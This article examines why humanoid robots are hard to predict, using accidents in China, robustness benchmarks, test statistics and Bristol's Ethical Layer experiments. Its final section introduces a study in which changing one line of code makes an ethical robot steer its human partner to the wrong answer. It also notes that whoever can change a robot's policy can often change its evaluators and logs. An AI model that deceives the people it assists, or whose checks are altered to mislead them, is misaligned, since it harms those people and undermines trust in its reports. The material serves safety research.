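# Predictability, self-evaluation and traceability of behaviour in humanoid robots

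## How a humanoid robot decides, checks and records what it does

A humanoid robot is built roughly like a person, with a torso, a head that carries cameras, two arms and, in full versions, two legs and hands with fingers. Its makers choose this shape so that it can use doors, stairs, furniture and tools built for people. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) also includes robots that have the upper body but roll on wheels or stand on a fixed base, provided that anyone reporting results on them says so. Older humanoids mostly ran movements that engineers had programmed in advance. Newer ones increasingly run on large neural networks that learn from recorded examples, and an engineer cannot tell from inspecting such a network what the robot will do in an unfamiliar kitchen. Some humanoids also run software that evaluates their own actions, but that software can be wrong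 too.

Humanoid robots are spreading quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 for the same six months, according to *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), from the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网. It is harder to say how many of these robots are at work. The closest figure is the 16,000 installations reported for 2025 in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Together with the 2026 shipments, that makes about 54,000 humanoids shipped or installed since the start of 2025, an unknown share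 of which have broken down or are in storage.

Few humanoid robots do factory work. In Counterpoint Research's half-year figures, entertainment, research and data collection (producing training material) accounted for more than 60 per cent of shipments. Service and guidance accounted for about 19 per cent, manufacturing 13 and warehousing 5. IDC also recorded the first shipments to homes, which were small, cheap models for teaching children and keeping people company. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places, where people near the robot have probably never seen its manual.

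### From a request to a movement

Suppose someone at a table says "bring me the cup" to a humanoid robot at the kitchen counter. Microphones pick up the words, cameras in the robot's head capture the room, and sensors in its joints measure its current posture. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes one such robot, Alex, an electric humanoid from the American research institute IHMC. Alex has just two colour cameras, set about as far apart as human eyes.

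Software then has to turn the pictures and words into a course of action. In Calvert's system, an operator builds this by hand as a tree of steps (find the object, walk to it, put the hand here relative to it, close the fingers), with conditions and retries between them. The alternative is to train a policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into movements. A policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. A robot running a VLA closes its fingers when the images show a cup between them because training has shaped the network to output that movement, not because someone wrote it as a step. Designers can also combine the approaches, using a planner to break the request into short tasks and a VLA to carry out each one.

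A whole-body controller usually sits between this software and the motors. It works out what every joint must do to bring the hand to the cup without toppling the robot, and it keeps doing so as the feet land and the weight shifts. Alex, for example, has 29 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, and each of its hands has six. The motors carry out the commands, the hand touches the cup, new images come in, and the loop starts again.

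At the same time, the robot runs evaluators and keeps a log. An evaluator is any part of the robot that judges its planned, current or finished actions. One might check that the arm's path stays clear of the person's face, and another might raise an alarm when the cup starts to slip. The log stores the software's inputs and outputs.

The learned parts of this chain can fail when conditions in use differ from those in training, a gap engineers call a distribution shift. Liu and colleagues point out that many current manipulation programs fail when the camera's viewpoint departs from the one in their training data. A humanoid can cause such a shift just by turning its head towards the person who spoke, which moves the cup to a part of the image where it never appeared in training.

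People can alter the chain at nearly every link:

- **Code.** Humanoids depend on the Linux operating system, on middleware that passes messages between the robot's parts, and on updates over the air, which Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, single out as a source of weaknesses that ordinary models of machine security do not fully cover.
- **Model weights.** These are the numbers inside a trained network. A new set can arrive as an ordinary file, and reading the file tells an engineer next to nothing about how the robot will now behave.
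- **Settings.** A force limit, a walking speed or the threshold for an alarm may be a single number. In Calvert's system the operator can change such numbers, and the steps themselves, while the robot is running.
- **Instructions.** With a VLA the request is itself an input to the policy, so different words can produce different movements with no change to the software.

Most of these changes are routine maintenance. But the evaluators and the log are also software with settings, and whoever can change the policy can often change them too.

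### Predictable, deterministic, repeatable, legible

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot's behaviour as predictable if someone who knows the task and the surroundings can anticipate its motion. This definition depends on an observer, unlike determinism, which means that a program always gives the same output for the same input. Repeatability is looser and concerns results, meaning that the robot does much the same thing on each run under similar conditions.

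A robot can be fully deterministic and still surprise the person using it. Pagliarani and colleagues mention an assistive arm whose motion does not reveal whether it will hand a cup over or set it down. An engineer could program such an arm to hold the cup out if the person's hand is within 40 centimetres and otherwise put it on the table. The same camera image would always produce the same movement, so the engineer could reproduce it exactly. But the person at the table does not know the rule and could not judge 40 centimetres by eye. If they reach for a cup of hot coffee and their hand is 41 centimetres away, the arm will swing away unexpectedly and could scald them.

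The problem is worse with a VLA, because the boundary is implicit in the model's weights rather than written down as a number, and it may move with the lighting. A real camera also almost never delivers exactly the same image twice, so a guarantee that the same input will produce the same output rarely applies. Conversely, a robot that varies each reach slightly at random but always ends at the person's hand is not deterministic, yet few people would call it unpredictable.

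Calvert similarly distinguishes the properties, asking for execution that approaches determinism and listing predictability separately. Repeatability, on this account, includes failing consistently. The dissertation has good evidence of consistent success. A Unitree H1-2 humanoid opened a door 32 times in a row in about five minutes, and Alex completed 11 push-door and 12 pull-door openings without a failure. However, conditions in such tests barely change from run to run. When IHMC's earlier humanoid Nadia attempted three doors in succession in 2024, it got through two and fell after opening the third.

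Calvert addresses unpredictability by previewing the robot's next motion on the operator's screen. A transparent copy of the robot performs the motion, and an arm can turn red if it cannot comfortably reach the planned position. The person being served at the table has no screen, so they may find the robot's behaviour baffling even when the operator can predict it.

That person can watch the robot's motion, which introduces a fourth property, legibility. Motion is legible if an onlooker who does not know the goal can infer it from the movement. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished legibility from predictability in 2013, and making a motion more legible can make it less predictable. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the standard example of a hand that reaches for one of two neighbouring objects. Anyone who knew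 the target would expect a straight reach, but for most of its length that reach could be heading for either object. A reach that curves early to one side reveals the target but is less like what someone who knew the target would expect.

Pagliarani and colleagues put numbers on both. For predictability they cut a finished movement into N steps and compute

(1/N) × log p(movement | goal, situation),

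where p comes from a model of what people expect. The higher the score, the closer the movement was to expectation. For legibility they turn the probability round and take p(goal | movement so far, situation) at each moment, then average over time with more weight on the early moments. Some invented figures make this concrete. Let a reach last two seconds, with the first counting double. A straight reach that leaves the onlooker at 50 per cent for one second and certain in the next scores (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 3, or about 0.67. An early curve that puts the onlooker at 90 per cent straight away scores about 0.93.

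This approach depends entirely on the model of human expectations. The proposal is to build the model from movements that people demonstrate, then correct it using a record of when people stop or redirect the robot. Pagliarani and colleagues accept that the result depends on whose expectations went into the model. For example, a nurse who works beside the robot every day would score it differently from a visitor to the ward.

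### Checking before, during and after

In self-evaluation, an evaluator inside the robot judges the robot's actions. The timing of the judgement determines what it can still prevent.

An evaluator can judge the robot's plan before its arm moves. Pagliarani and colleagues consider a humanoid that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. They define the safety margin for contact force as 1 minus the ratio of actual to permitted force, so a touch at 60 per cent of the limit leaves a margin of 0.4, and a negative margin is a violation. Because the robot must predict the force before it acts, they want it to use a pessimistic estimate of the margin, a lower bound that the real margin falls below in no more than a chosen share of trials, such as one in twenty. The robot may take an action if this bound is positive. If no available action has a positive bound, it must switch to a fallback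 that its designers defined beforehand. The rule is sensible, but the one-in-twenty limit applies only to patients who move like those in the trials, so it doesn't cover a patient who lurches forward in some new way.

While the robot acts, an evaluator called a failure detector raises an alarm when the policy seems to be failing or about to fail. A simple version already works on real humanoids. In one of Calvert's tests, a person kept disturbing Nadia's attempts to open a door, and the robot retried five times before it got through. Engineers had written the retry logic for that task, knowing what a failed door opening looks like. Nobody has a list of what failures look like for a VLA that might encounter any object in any kitchen.

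A working detector can also make the robot harder to predict. If the arm stops halfway with a full cup, a person watching cannot tell whether the robot is being careful, waiting for them, changing its plan or breaking down. Pagliarani and colleagues list similar explanations for a hesitation and warn that a safety filter that acts only at the boundary of what is safe may intervene abruptly.

Afterwards, an evaluator can judge whether the task succeeded by checking whether the cup is in the person's hand, on the table or on the floor. This judgement comes too late to prevent a failed handover, but it determines whether the robot tries again and what outcome goes into the log. If the evaluator mistakes a cup on the table for a completed handover, any later count of successes from that log will include the error.

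All of these checks, no matter when they run, can fail because an evaluator inside the robot often relies on the same cameras as the policy. If glare hides the cup, neither the policy nor the evaluator can detect it.

### Tracing an action and explaining it

Traceability is the ability to establish afterwards what a robot did, on what inputs, and which versions of its software and evaluators were running. Calvert asks for a log that records, over time, the robot's sensor data (ideally with nothing lost to compression), the state and parameters of the behaviour, the controller's variables and the position of the body. An engineer can then scrub through a run like a video. For the swing of the coffee cup, the engineer would also need the version of the policy, the version of each evaluator and every edit anyone made, since an operator may be able to rewrite a behaviour while the robot is running.

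An explanation is an account of why the robot acted as it did, in terms a person can follow. Even complete traceability does not provide one. With the stored images and the right weights, an engineer may be able to make a vision-language-action (VLA) model reproduce a movement without being able to give any reason for it beyond the values of several billion weights. Conversely, a robot that carries a language model can answer "why did you put it down?" fluently with no record to support the answer, which may be false. An investigator therefore needs the record first, if only to test the explanation against it. The ethical black box, a proposed recorder for robots modelled on the aircraft flight data recorder, is based on this idea.

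### Four questions

Anyone who has to share a room with a humanoid robot, or is responsible for one, faces four questions. Why is the robot's behaviour hard to predict, as accidents in public keep showing? Can anyone trust the robot's own evaluation of that behaviour? How can people record and trace both the robot's actions and the evaluators? What happens when someone deliberately alters the robot?

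In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025 in four areas: physical safety, cybersecurity and software robustness, standards and regulation, and ethics and society. Most of the work was on physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, softening contact and handling falls and broken hardware. The other areas received less attention, and the standards lagged behind the technology.

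The emphasis on physical safety is understandable, since a falling humanoid can hurt someone today. But a robot that limits the force of every contact may still be hard to predict, as Pagliarani and colleagues observe, and limiting force does not show who last edited the robot's software. Deliberate alteration falls under cybersecurity, one of the less covered areas in Sárosi's count. Much of the experimental evidence on self-evaluation and tampering comes from robot arms, wheeled robots and simulation, so how well it applies to humanoids is partly a guess.

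## Accidents and robustness tests: why behaviour is hard to predict

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing a martial arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, China, kicked a small boy in the stomach during a spinning kick. Eleven weeks later, another humanoid sprinting along an indoor track in Beijing failed to stop, hit an obstacle and fell over, giving off sparks. Videos of both accidents went viral, but neither shows why the accident happened, and the press reports contain no technical account of either.

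### The kick in Urumqi

*China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster TVB News, reports that the boy had no serious injuries and that his parents went to the police. His mother complained that the staff were slow to react, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, which cites Shanghai Daily. The park had no solid barrier around the robot, and many children were standing close to it, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊).

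The robot was probably a G1, made by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. Futurism, an American technology site, gives its weight as roughly 70 pounds (32 kilograms) and its joint torque as more than 100 newton metres. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, puts the force of its kick at about 100 newtons, which is probably too low. A ten-kilogram bag lying on the floor presses down with that much force. If the foot and shin hit like a two-kilogram weight moving at 5 metres per second, and the child's body stops them in a twentieth of a second, the average force is 200 newtons and the peak is higher.

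*Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, notes that the exact cause of the kick was not established. The coverage includes no log from the robot and does not make clear whether the robot had any way to detect a person within reach.

It is also unclear who or what was controlling the robot. The Russian state broadcaster's RT en Español reports in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) that the boy's parents said staff were operating the robot and it was not autonomous. Futurism also implies remote control but gives no source. Lim describes such events as showcases for preprogrammed moves.

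These accounts may all be right, because a remote operator, a set routine and a learned policy could all have contributed to the same kick. A staff member with a handset could have chosen a spinning kick from a menu. The robot would then have played back a stored motion while a learned controller adjusted its joints many times a second to keep it upright. This is a guess, but it fits what a park manager told 中国新闻周刊, that people with no experience learn to run these robots very easily because all they need is a remote control.

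Each version calls for a different remedy. If the operator started the kick with the boy already in range, the park needs better operators. If the boy leaned in after the kick had begun, only a barrier or a sensor could have protected him. If the robot had drifted from its mark, the fault lies in its balance or positioning. With a log of times and joint angles, investigators could probably establish in an afternoon which version is correct. The same week, the Hong Kong lawmaker Wong Kam-fai asked whether the government would make developers keep records of their algorithms' decisions. TVB News reported that the technology secretary, Sun Dong, promised only to monitor the technology closely and act "as necessary".

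The people responsible for a similar kick in Xiangyang did give a cause. In November 2025 a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face while she was visiting the city's science museum with her kindergarten. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News) reports in *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) that staff were testing the robot before the show had opened to the public and misjudged the safe distance. 中国新闻周刊 adds that the museum spoke of an operating error and that the operator was still in training. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the side that had to pay compensation, and the family asked several times for the operator's training records without getting them.

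In some accidents of this kind, the robot does not do what its operator told it to do. In February 2026 a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path during a show in a Chengdu shopping centre, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, reports that a dancing robot hit a child in the face and carried on with its routine. The Shaanxi robot's behaviour seems to have been perfectly repeatable, which was the problem, because it would have made the same movement whether or not a child was there.

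### The crash in Beijing

The Beijing crash is harder to reconstruct, partly because so many robots crashed there. It happened around 20 August, while teams were practising for the second World Humanoid Robot Games. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a robot that ran past the finish line at full speed, hit a cushioned wall, staggered backwards and fell, with sparks coming from its hip. *运动会名场面！一机器人高速过弯刹不住撞上配电箱* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reports that the robot failed to slow down at a bend and hit a padded electrical box. *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026) reports that it veered off the track near the finish, and is the only one of the three to identify it as a Unitree H1.

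Some of these differences may come from mixing up two crashes. Landymore mentions a second video, in which Unitree's new "Superman" robot runs into an electrical box and lands on its rear. Landymore could not independently confirm the first video but considered it real because people filmed the crash from several angles. It seems safe to say that a humanoid ran fast during practice, did not brake in time and broke at the waist or hip when it hit something. It remains uncertain which robot this was, and the reports do not explain why it failed to brake.

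Landymore notes that the rules of this year's games required the robots to complete their runs autonomously. That makes a remote driver less likely, but a practice run need not follow competition rules. The running motion almost certainly came from a learned policy, since at least one of the leading teams produced its gait that way.

Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres for large humanoids in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Other robots collapsed when the starting pistol fired, twitched while clearing obstacles or ran into the safety wall because they could not brake. In *人型ロボット100メートル走を専門家が解説 なぜ最後は必ず「壁に激突」するのか* (2026), the Japanese edition of People's Daily (人民網日本語版) asked an expert why the sprinters always end up hitting the wall. A spectator could therefore predict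 fairly well that a robot would hit the wall, but not how it would hit it or where it would land.

### A body that is always about to fall

A robot arm bolted to a table stays where it is when its software freezes. A standing humanoid falls over. Engineers often model it as an upside-down pendulum, with all the weight at one point at height h above the feet. If that point is a small distance x away from the spot directly above the foot, gravity pulls it further out with acceleration

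x″ = (g/h) × x,

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The further the body leans, the faster it tips. Starting from rest at a distance x₀, the lean after t seconds is x₀ × cosh(t/T), where T is the square root of h/g. For a centre of mass 0.9 metres up, T is about 0.3 seconds.

If the robot starts with a lean of one centimetre, the formula gives a lean of 2.7 centimetres after half a second and nearly 14 after a full second. After a second and a half it gives 70 centimetres, but by then the robot is falling and the approximation no longer holds. An error of one millimetre in the robot's estimate of its own posture grows at the same rate. The controller corrects the lean before it gets that far, by shifting pressure under the foot or taking a step. But it must keep doing so, and its measurements are always slightly old and slightly wrong.

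Walking makes a robot's behaviour even harder to predict, because contact with the ground is close to all-or-nothing. A toe either clears a cable or catches on it, and a sole either grips or slips. Two strides that differ by a millimetre can therefore have completely different outcomes, unlike two similar movements of an arm through empty air.

A running robot must also be able to stop. Tiangong Ultra's time corresponds to an average speed of 11.6 metres per second. A two-legged robot can slow down only by planting its feet ahead of its centre of mass, and if it brakes too hard for how far ahead they are, it pitches forward over them. In the pendulum model the greatest steady braking is g × d/h, where d is how far ahead the feet push on average and h is the height of the centre of mass. With d at 30 centimetres and h at 90, that is 3.3 metres per second squared, and the robot needs about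 20 metres and three and a half seconds to stop. If the feet land only 20 centimetres ahead, it needs about 31 metres, which can make it hit a wall it would otherwise have stopped short of.

Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the centre that built Tiangong Ultra, told Yicai Global that controlling motion becomes extremely difficult at very high speeds, and that robots can lose their balance on bends if their algorithms are not optimal. Tang gave today's humanoids 60 out of 100 and attributed the missing 40 points to a lack of finely tuned control that stays stable over long periods.

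A humanoid robot can still be dangerous after it falls. Futurism describes a G1 that lost its balance in front of a crowd, thrashed its limbs on the ground and bloodied a man's nose. NDTV reports that a robot at a school sports day in Xinjiang tripped over itself and then threw kung-fu kicks at the performers around it. The robot's controller had probably learned to kick while standing and continued the kicks while the robot was lying down. If so, its training had not given it a sensible response for that posture.

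### Practice in a simulator

Most of the best running and dancing controllers learn in simulation, where engineers run thousands of virtual copies of the robot at once. A reward, which is a number, goes up when a copy moves fast and stays upright, and goes down when it falls or wastes energy. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy's weights to increase the reward. The engineers choose this reward rather than the movement itself.

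A robot's trained behaviour can surprise even its developers. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot called Tien Kung Omni won a 400-metre final in 45.66 seconds with its hands held up near its face, although its developers had designed a human-style arm swing. Han Gang, a motion control expert at the company that developed it, told Global Times (*Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'*, 2026) that the robot settled into this posture over many rounds of simulated training. Swinging the arms fast puts a heavy load on the shoulder joints, heats them and uses up energy, so the new posture helped the robot last the full distance.

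The explanation is good, and an engineer might have worked it out beforehand, but the engineers gave it only after they had seen the gait. This unexpected gait was harmless and won a race. The same method could also find a movement that scores well but risks hitting a bystander in the head with an elbow, because the reward measures only what the engineers thought to include.

If a team rewards speed and ends every simulated run at the finish line, the policy gets no practice at slowing down. There is no evidence in the reports that this happened in Beijing, but it would explain why robots can run very well for 100 metres, then fail to stop and hit a wall.

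A policy that works in the simulator also has to work on a physical robot, where the motors respond a few milliseconds late, the floor is softer or more slippery than the virtual one, the joints have some play and the battery voltage sags. Engineers call this the gap between simulation and reality. Each difference is small, but the pendulum equation applies to small errors too. The gap matters more at higher speeds. A delay of 20 milliseconds hardly affects a robot standing still, but a robot running at 11.6 metres per second covers 23 centimetres in that time.

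The usual remedy is to vary the simulator. Each virtual copy gets its own friction, motor strength and delay, so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. This works very well, and the Beijing records would be hard to imagine without it. However, somebody has to choose which quantities to vary and by how much, so a policy trained on floors of every slipperiness may never have encountered a loose mat.

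Teams therefore test on the real track as well. According to 快科技, they use the warm-up sessions to check their algorithms and mechanical parts under actual conditions. The August crash happened in one of these sessions, so in that sense the test served its purpose, although a robot was lost.

### Models that roll dice

A humanoid that fetches a cup on request is more likely to use a VLA than the robots in Urumqi and Beijing, which were kicking and running. Many VLAs choose their movements partly at random. One popular design, which the American company Physical Intelligence uses in its model π0, starts with a list of random numbers. Over several rounds, the network adjusts these numbers into a short sequence of arm positions that suits the camera images and the instruction. Different random numbers lead to a different sequence, even if the images are identical.

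Designers have a good reason to make the network sample from possible movements. Suppose a vase stands between the hand and the cup, and the people who recorded the training examples went round it on the left half of the time and on the right the other half. A network that learned the average of these movements would drive the hand straight into the vase, while a network that samples will move it round one side or the other. However, neither a person watching nor the engineers can know in advance which side it will be.

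An engineer can remove this randomness by fixing the starting numbers. The robot then makes the same movement for the same images, which is useful for reconstructing an accident. But like the assistive arm that follows a hidden 40-centimetre rule, the robot can be consistent without anyone knowing beforehand what it will do. Some VLAs use no random numbers, and they are brittle too.

Many VLAs also generate a sequence of movements, often lasting about half a second, that the robot carries out before the model processes new camera images. If a child's hand appears on the table just after the sequence starts, the policy will not respond to it until the next sequence.

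### People who step into reach

The robot's makers have least control over the people around it. Lim reports that the boy in Urumqi leaned in close just as the robot began its spinning kick. If such a kick took 0.7 seconds and an excited child moved at 2 metres per second, the child would cover 1.4 metres before the foot came round. An operator could check that the floor was clear and press the button, and the robot could still hit somebody, because human reactions would take up much of the 0.7 seconds.

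The park manager who spoke to 中国新闻周刊 under the pseudonym Huang Nan requires four fixed operators to run the robots, a safety officer to attend every show, and staff to clear the crowd before any large movement. The robots also make no big, fast movements while interacting with children. These rules are sensible, but the manager admitted that the industry has no common standard, that operators do not really know what would count as compliant, and that everything depends on self-discipline. The magazine also cites a forecast that China's robot rental market will grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. If the forecast is even roughly right, most of the people running these shows are new to the work.

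Crowds also differ from the engineers who test a robot in the laboratory, who know how far its leg swings and stay out of the way. A robot can encounter forty children in an afternoon after months of testing in which nobody walked up to hug it.

The same movement can be safe or dangerous depending on who is there. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of pouring boiling water. The tilt and flow are identical whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a robot tested only on the pouring motion would get full marks both times. The article concludes that no bench test in a factory can predict what a model trained on internet data will do with an unfamiliar object in a messy room. That is a little too strong, since tests can at least reveal which kinds of change do the most damage.

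### LIBERO-Plus: changing one thing at a time

Senyu Fei, Siyin Wang and colleagues ran such a test in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025). They started from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks in which a single robot arm moves bowls, bottles and other household objects around a table. Many VLAs succeed in more than 90 per cent of these tasks, but the test scenes look almost exactly like those in their training examples.

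LIBERO-Plus keeps the tasks and changes the scenes. The researchers made about 10,000 variants, each altered in one of seven ways, graded them by difficulty, and tested a range of published models on them. Most of the changes would hardly bother a person. The table gives approximate success rates for two of the models, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA-OFT is a refined version of an open VLA and uses no random numbers when it picks a movement.

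| What changed | Examples | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original LIBERO) | | 97% | 94% |
| Camera viewpoint | Camera moved, turned or further away | 56% | 14% |
| Robot's starting posture | Joints begin at different angles | 32% | 6% |
| Wording of the instruction | Paraphrases, extra chatter | 80% | 59% |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, shadows | 89% | 85% |
| Background | Different walls or table surface | 93% | 81% |
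| Image noise | Blur, fog | 76% | 79% |
| Arrangement of objects | Extra objects, target moved | 74% | 69% |

OpenVLA-OFT's success rate falls by about four percentage points when the tablecloth is changed, and by 65 when the arm starts in a slightly different position. Few people would have guessed that the arm's starting position matters more, and a customer who saw the robot cope with a new table and dim light would probably conclude that it could cope with anything. Removing randomness does not solve the problem. OpenVLA-OFT is deterministic in an unchanged simulator, and it still fails about two times in three when its arm starts in a new position.

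Rephrasing the instructions did not reduce the models' success much, but this does not show that the models understood them. Further experiments suggested that the models tended to ignore the instructions altogether. They had apparently learned which task goes with which scene. A robot that had learned to bring the cup in a particular scene might well bring it even when someone asked for the plate.

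These tests all took place in simulation, with an arm fixed in place. The simulated arm does not have to balance, and nobody walks into it. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. However, a humanoid's viewpoint and starting posture, the two most damaging things to change in the tests, change nearly every time it walks up to a table.

Real humanoids at the 2026 games had similar problems. Gao Naixiang, an engineer at Unitree, described interrupted movements, target-recognition errors and failed grasps to Yicai Global, and called them typical of robots in complex real-world settings. Nobody at the games varied conditions one at a time, so the games cannot show which change caused which failure.

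### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose the maker of a humanoid tests it 300 times on handing over a cup, and it never fails. A buyer would like to know how often it might fail in use. Let p be the share of attempts that fail, and let every attempt be independent of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean streak would be a strange piece of luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5 per cent and look for the largest p that still gives the streak at least that much of a chance:

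(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 runs without a failure, the bound is 1 per cent. The true failure rate may be much lower, but the test cannot rule out 1 per cent. At that rate, a robot that performs 1,000 actions a day would fail ten times a day. One failure in the 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

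The Unitree humanoid opened a door 32 times in a row for Calvert, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 9 per cent. For Alex's 11 push-door openings, the bound is about 24 per cent (3/n is a little rough for such small numbers). These bounds are too low, because the attempts were hardly independent. If something about the door suited the robot, it probably did so all 32 times.

The bound also holds only for the mix of situations in the test. A robot has a separate failure rate for each situation, and its overall rate is the average of these, weighted by how often each situation occurs. A distribution shift changes the weights. Suppose the camera was in its proper position for all 300 clean runs, but in use it has been knocked out of line for one action in ten. If the robot then fails 44 per cent of the time, as OpenVLA-OFT did with a moved camera, those actions alone add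 4.4 percentage points to its failure rate. That is 44 failures a day, compared with the maximum of ten implied by the test.

A software update has a similar effect, because new weights make a new policy and the 300 runs tested the old one. A maker that updates its robots every fortnight would have to repeat the runs every fortnight or justify carrying over the old results. A maker may also be tempted to fix a fault, restart the test and repeat this until it gets 300 clean runs. Even a robot that fails 1 per cent of the time completes 300 runs without a failure about one time in twenty, so with enough attempts it will eventually pass.

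Finally, the bound gives all failures equal weight, whether the robot spills a cup or kicks someone in the face. For serious failures, a buyer would want a rate far below 1 per cent, and the number of runs needed to demonstrate it quickly becomes unmanageable. Showing that a robot injures someone in fewer than one action in a million takes three million runs without an injury. At two minutes each, that is more than eleven years of continuous testing.

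### Will more training data fix it?

Many people who build these robots would reply that these failures reflect an early stage of development, and that training models on more varied situations will reduce them. There is good evidence for this. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, using wheeled robots with two arms. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional examples with altered scenes, and its success rate with a moved camera rose to about 93 per cent, which shows that VLAs can learn to handle new viewpoints.

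The same experiment also weakens the reply, because the retrained model still succeeded only about 30 per cent of the time when the starting posture changed. The extra data fixed one weakness but barely improved the other, and it is not obvious that anyone could have predicted which. Perhaps a different set of examples would fix the posture problem as well. Even so, the researchers were training against seven kinds of change they had already listed, and a kitchen contains other kinds too.

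Better training also does little about some of the causes above. It can make a controller faster at correcting a lean, but it cannot change how fast a tall body tips. It will not stop a trainee operator from pressing the wrong button, or a child from leaning in. A model could, and probably should, learn to detect children and hold back its kick, but someone would then have to show that it does so reliably, and a failure detector needs the same kind of proof.

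The more reliable a robot becomes, the harder its failure rate is to measure. A morning of testing produces plenty of failures to study when the rate is 10 per cent, but laboratory tests may never produce one when the rate is one in 100,000. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each perform 1,000 actions a day would complete three million actions in three days, enough for the one-in-a-million bound. But those robots would already be working among people, who would in effect be taking part in the test. The result would also be meaningful only if all the robots ran the same version of the software and somebody reliably recorded every failure.

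## The NAO robot whose ethical rules were reversed by one line of code

Tests before delivery cannot cover every situation a robot will meet. Since 2014, researchers at Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England have worked on a check that runs while the robot operates. Software simulates each action the robot could take, predicts where the robot and any person nearby would end up, scores the outcomes and picks an action by its score. The method worked in simple experiments with humanoid robots. Then two of the researchers changed one line of the program, and a robot that had been steering its partner to the right answer began steering its partner to the wrong one.

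### A rescue from a virtual hole

The first robots used in this work were e-pucks, which run on wheels and fit in a hand. Alan Winfield, a co-founder of the laboratory, describes the experiment in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014). One e-puck drove towards a goal while a second, standing in for a human, drove straight at a virtual hole in the floor. The researchers told the first robot where the hole was. If the human would be equally safe whatever the first robot did, it was programmed to take an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it took the action with the least bad outcome for the human, even at the risk of a collision. In every trial, the first robot drove into the second robot's path, and the second robot's collision avoidance turned it away from the hole.

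The researchers then sent a second "human" towards the hole and deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between them. In 33 runs, it saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. The robot always had time to save one, but it sometimes set off towards one, turned towards the other almost at once, and reached neither. Winfield called this dithering. The evaluator started afresh at each step and nothing made it keep to its previous choice, so the robot could make a series of defensible decisions and still save no one. An onlooker could not have predicted the result of a run, because it depended on small differences in timing and direction.

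### The Ethical Layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the method to the NAO, a humanoid about 60 centimetres tall made by Aldebaran. They put the evaluator in separate software, the Ethical Layer, which can override the robot's ordinary controller. This separation lets the layer check an action just before the robot carries it out, and lets engineers examine the layer without having to analyse the whole controller.

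The Bristol researchers used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from science fiction, as the robot's rules. A robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. The researchers didn't consider these laws a serious code of ethics, but the laws are well known and easy to test. In four experiments, the NAO avoided a dangerous spot, walked to it when ordered to, blocked a second NAO that was heading for danger, and put off an order until it had blocked the other robot.

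The simulation was crude. It assumed that the human would walk in a straight line, stop within half a metre of the robot and prefer obedience to disobedience. These assumptions held because another NAO stood in for the human, and the researchers had programmed it to walk and stop that way. To prevent needless switching between actions, the layer imposed an action only if its score exceeded the next best score by at least 0.2.

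### Five actions, once a second

The experiment with the changed line is a version of the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and a player bets on where it is. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) imagine a robot assistant called Walter that can see through the cups and points the player to the right one.

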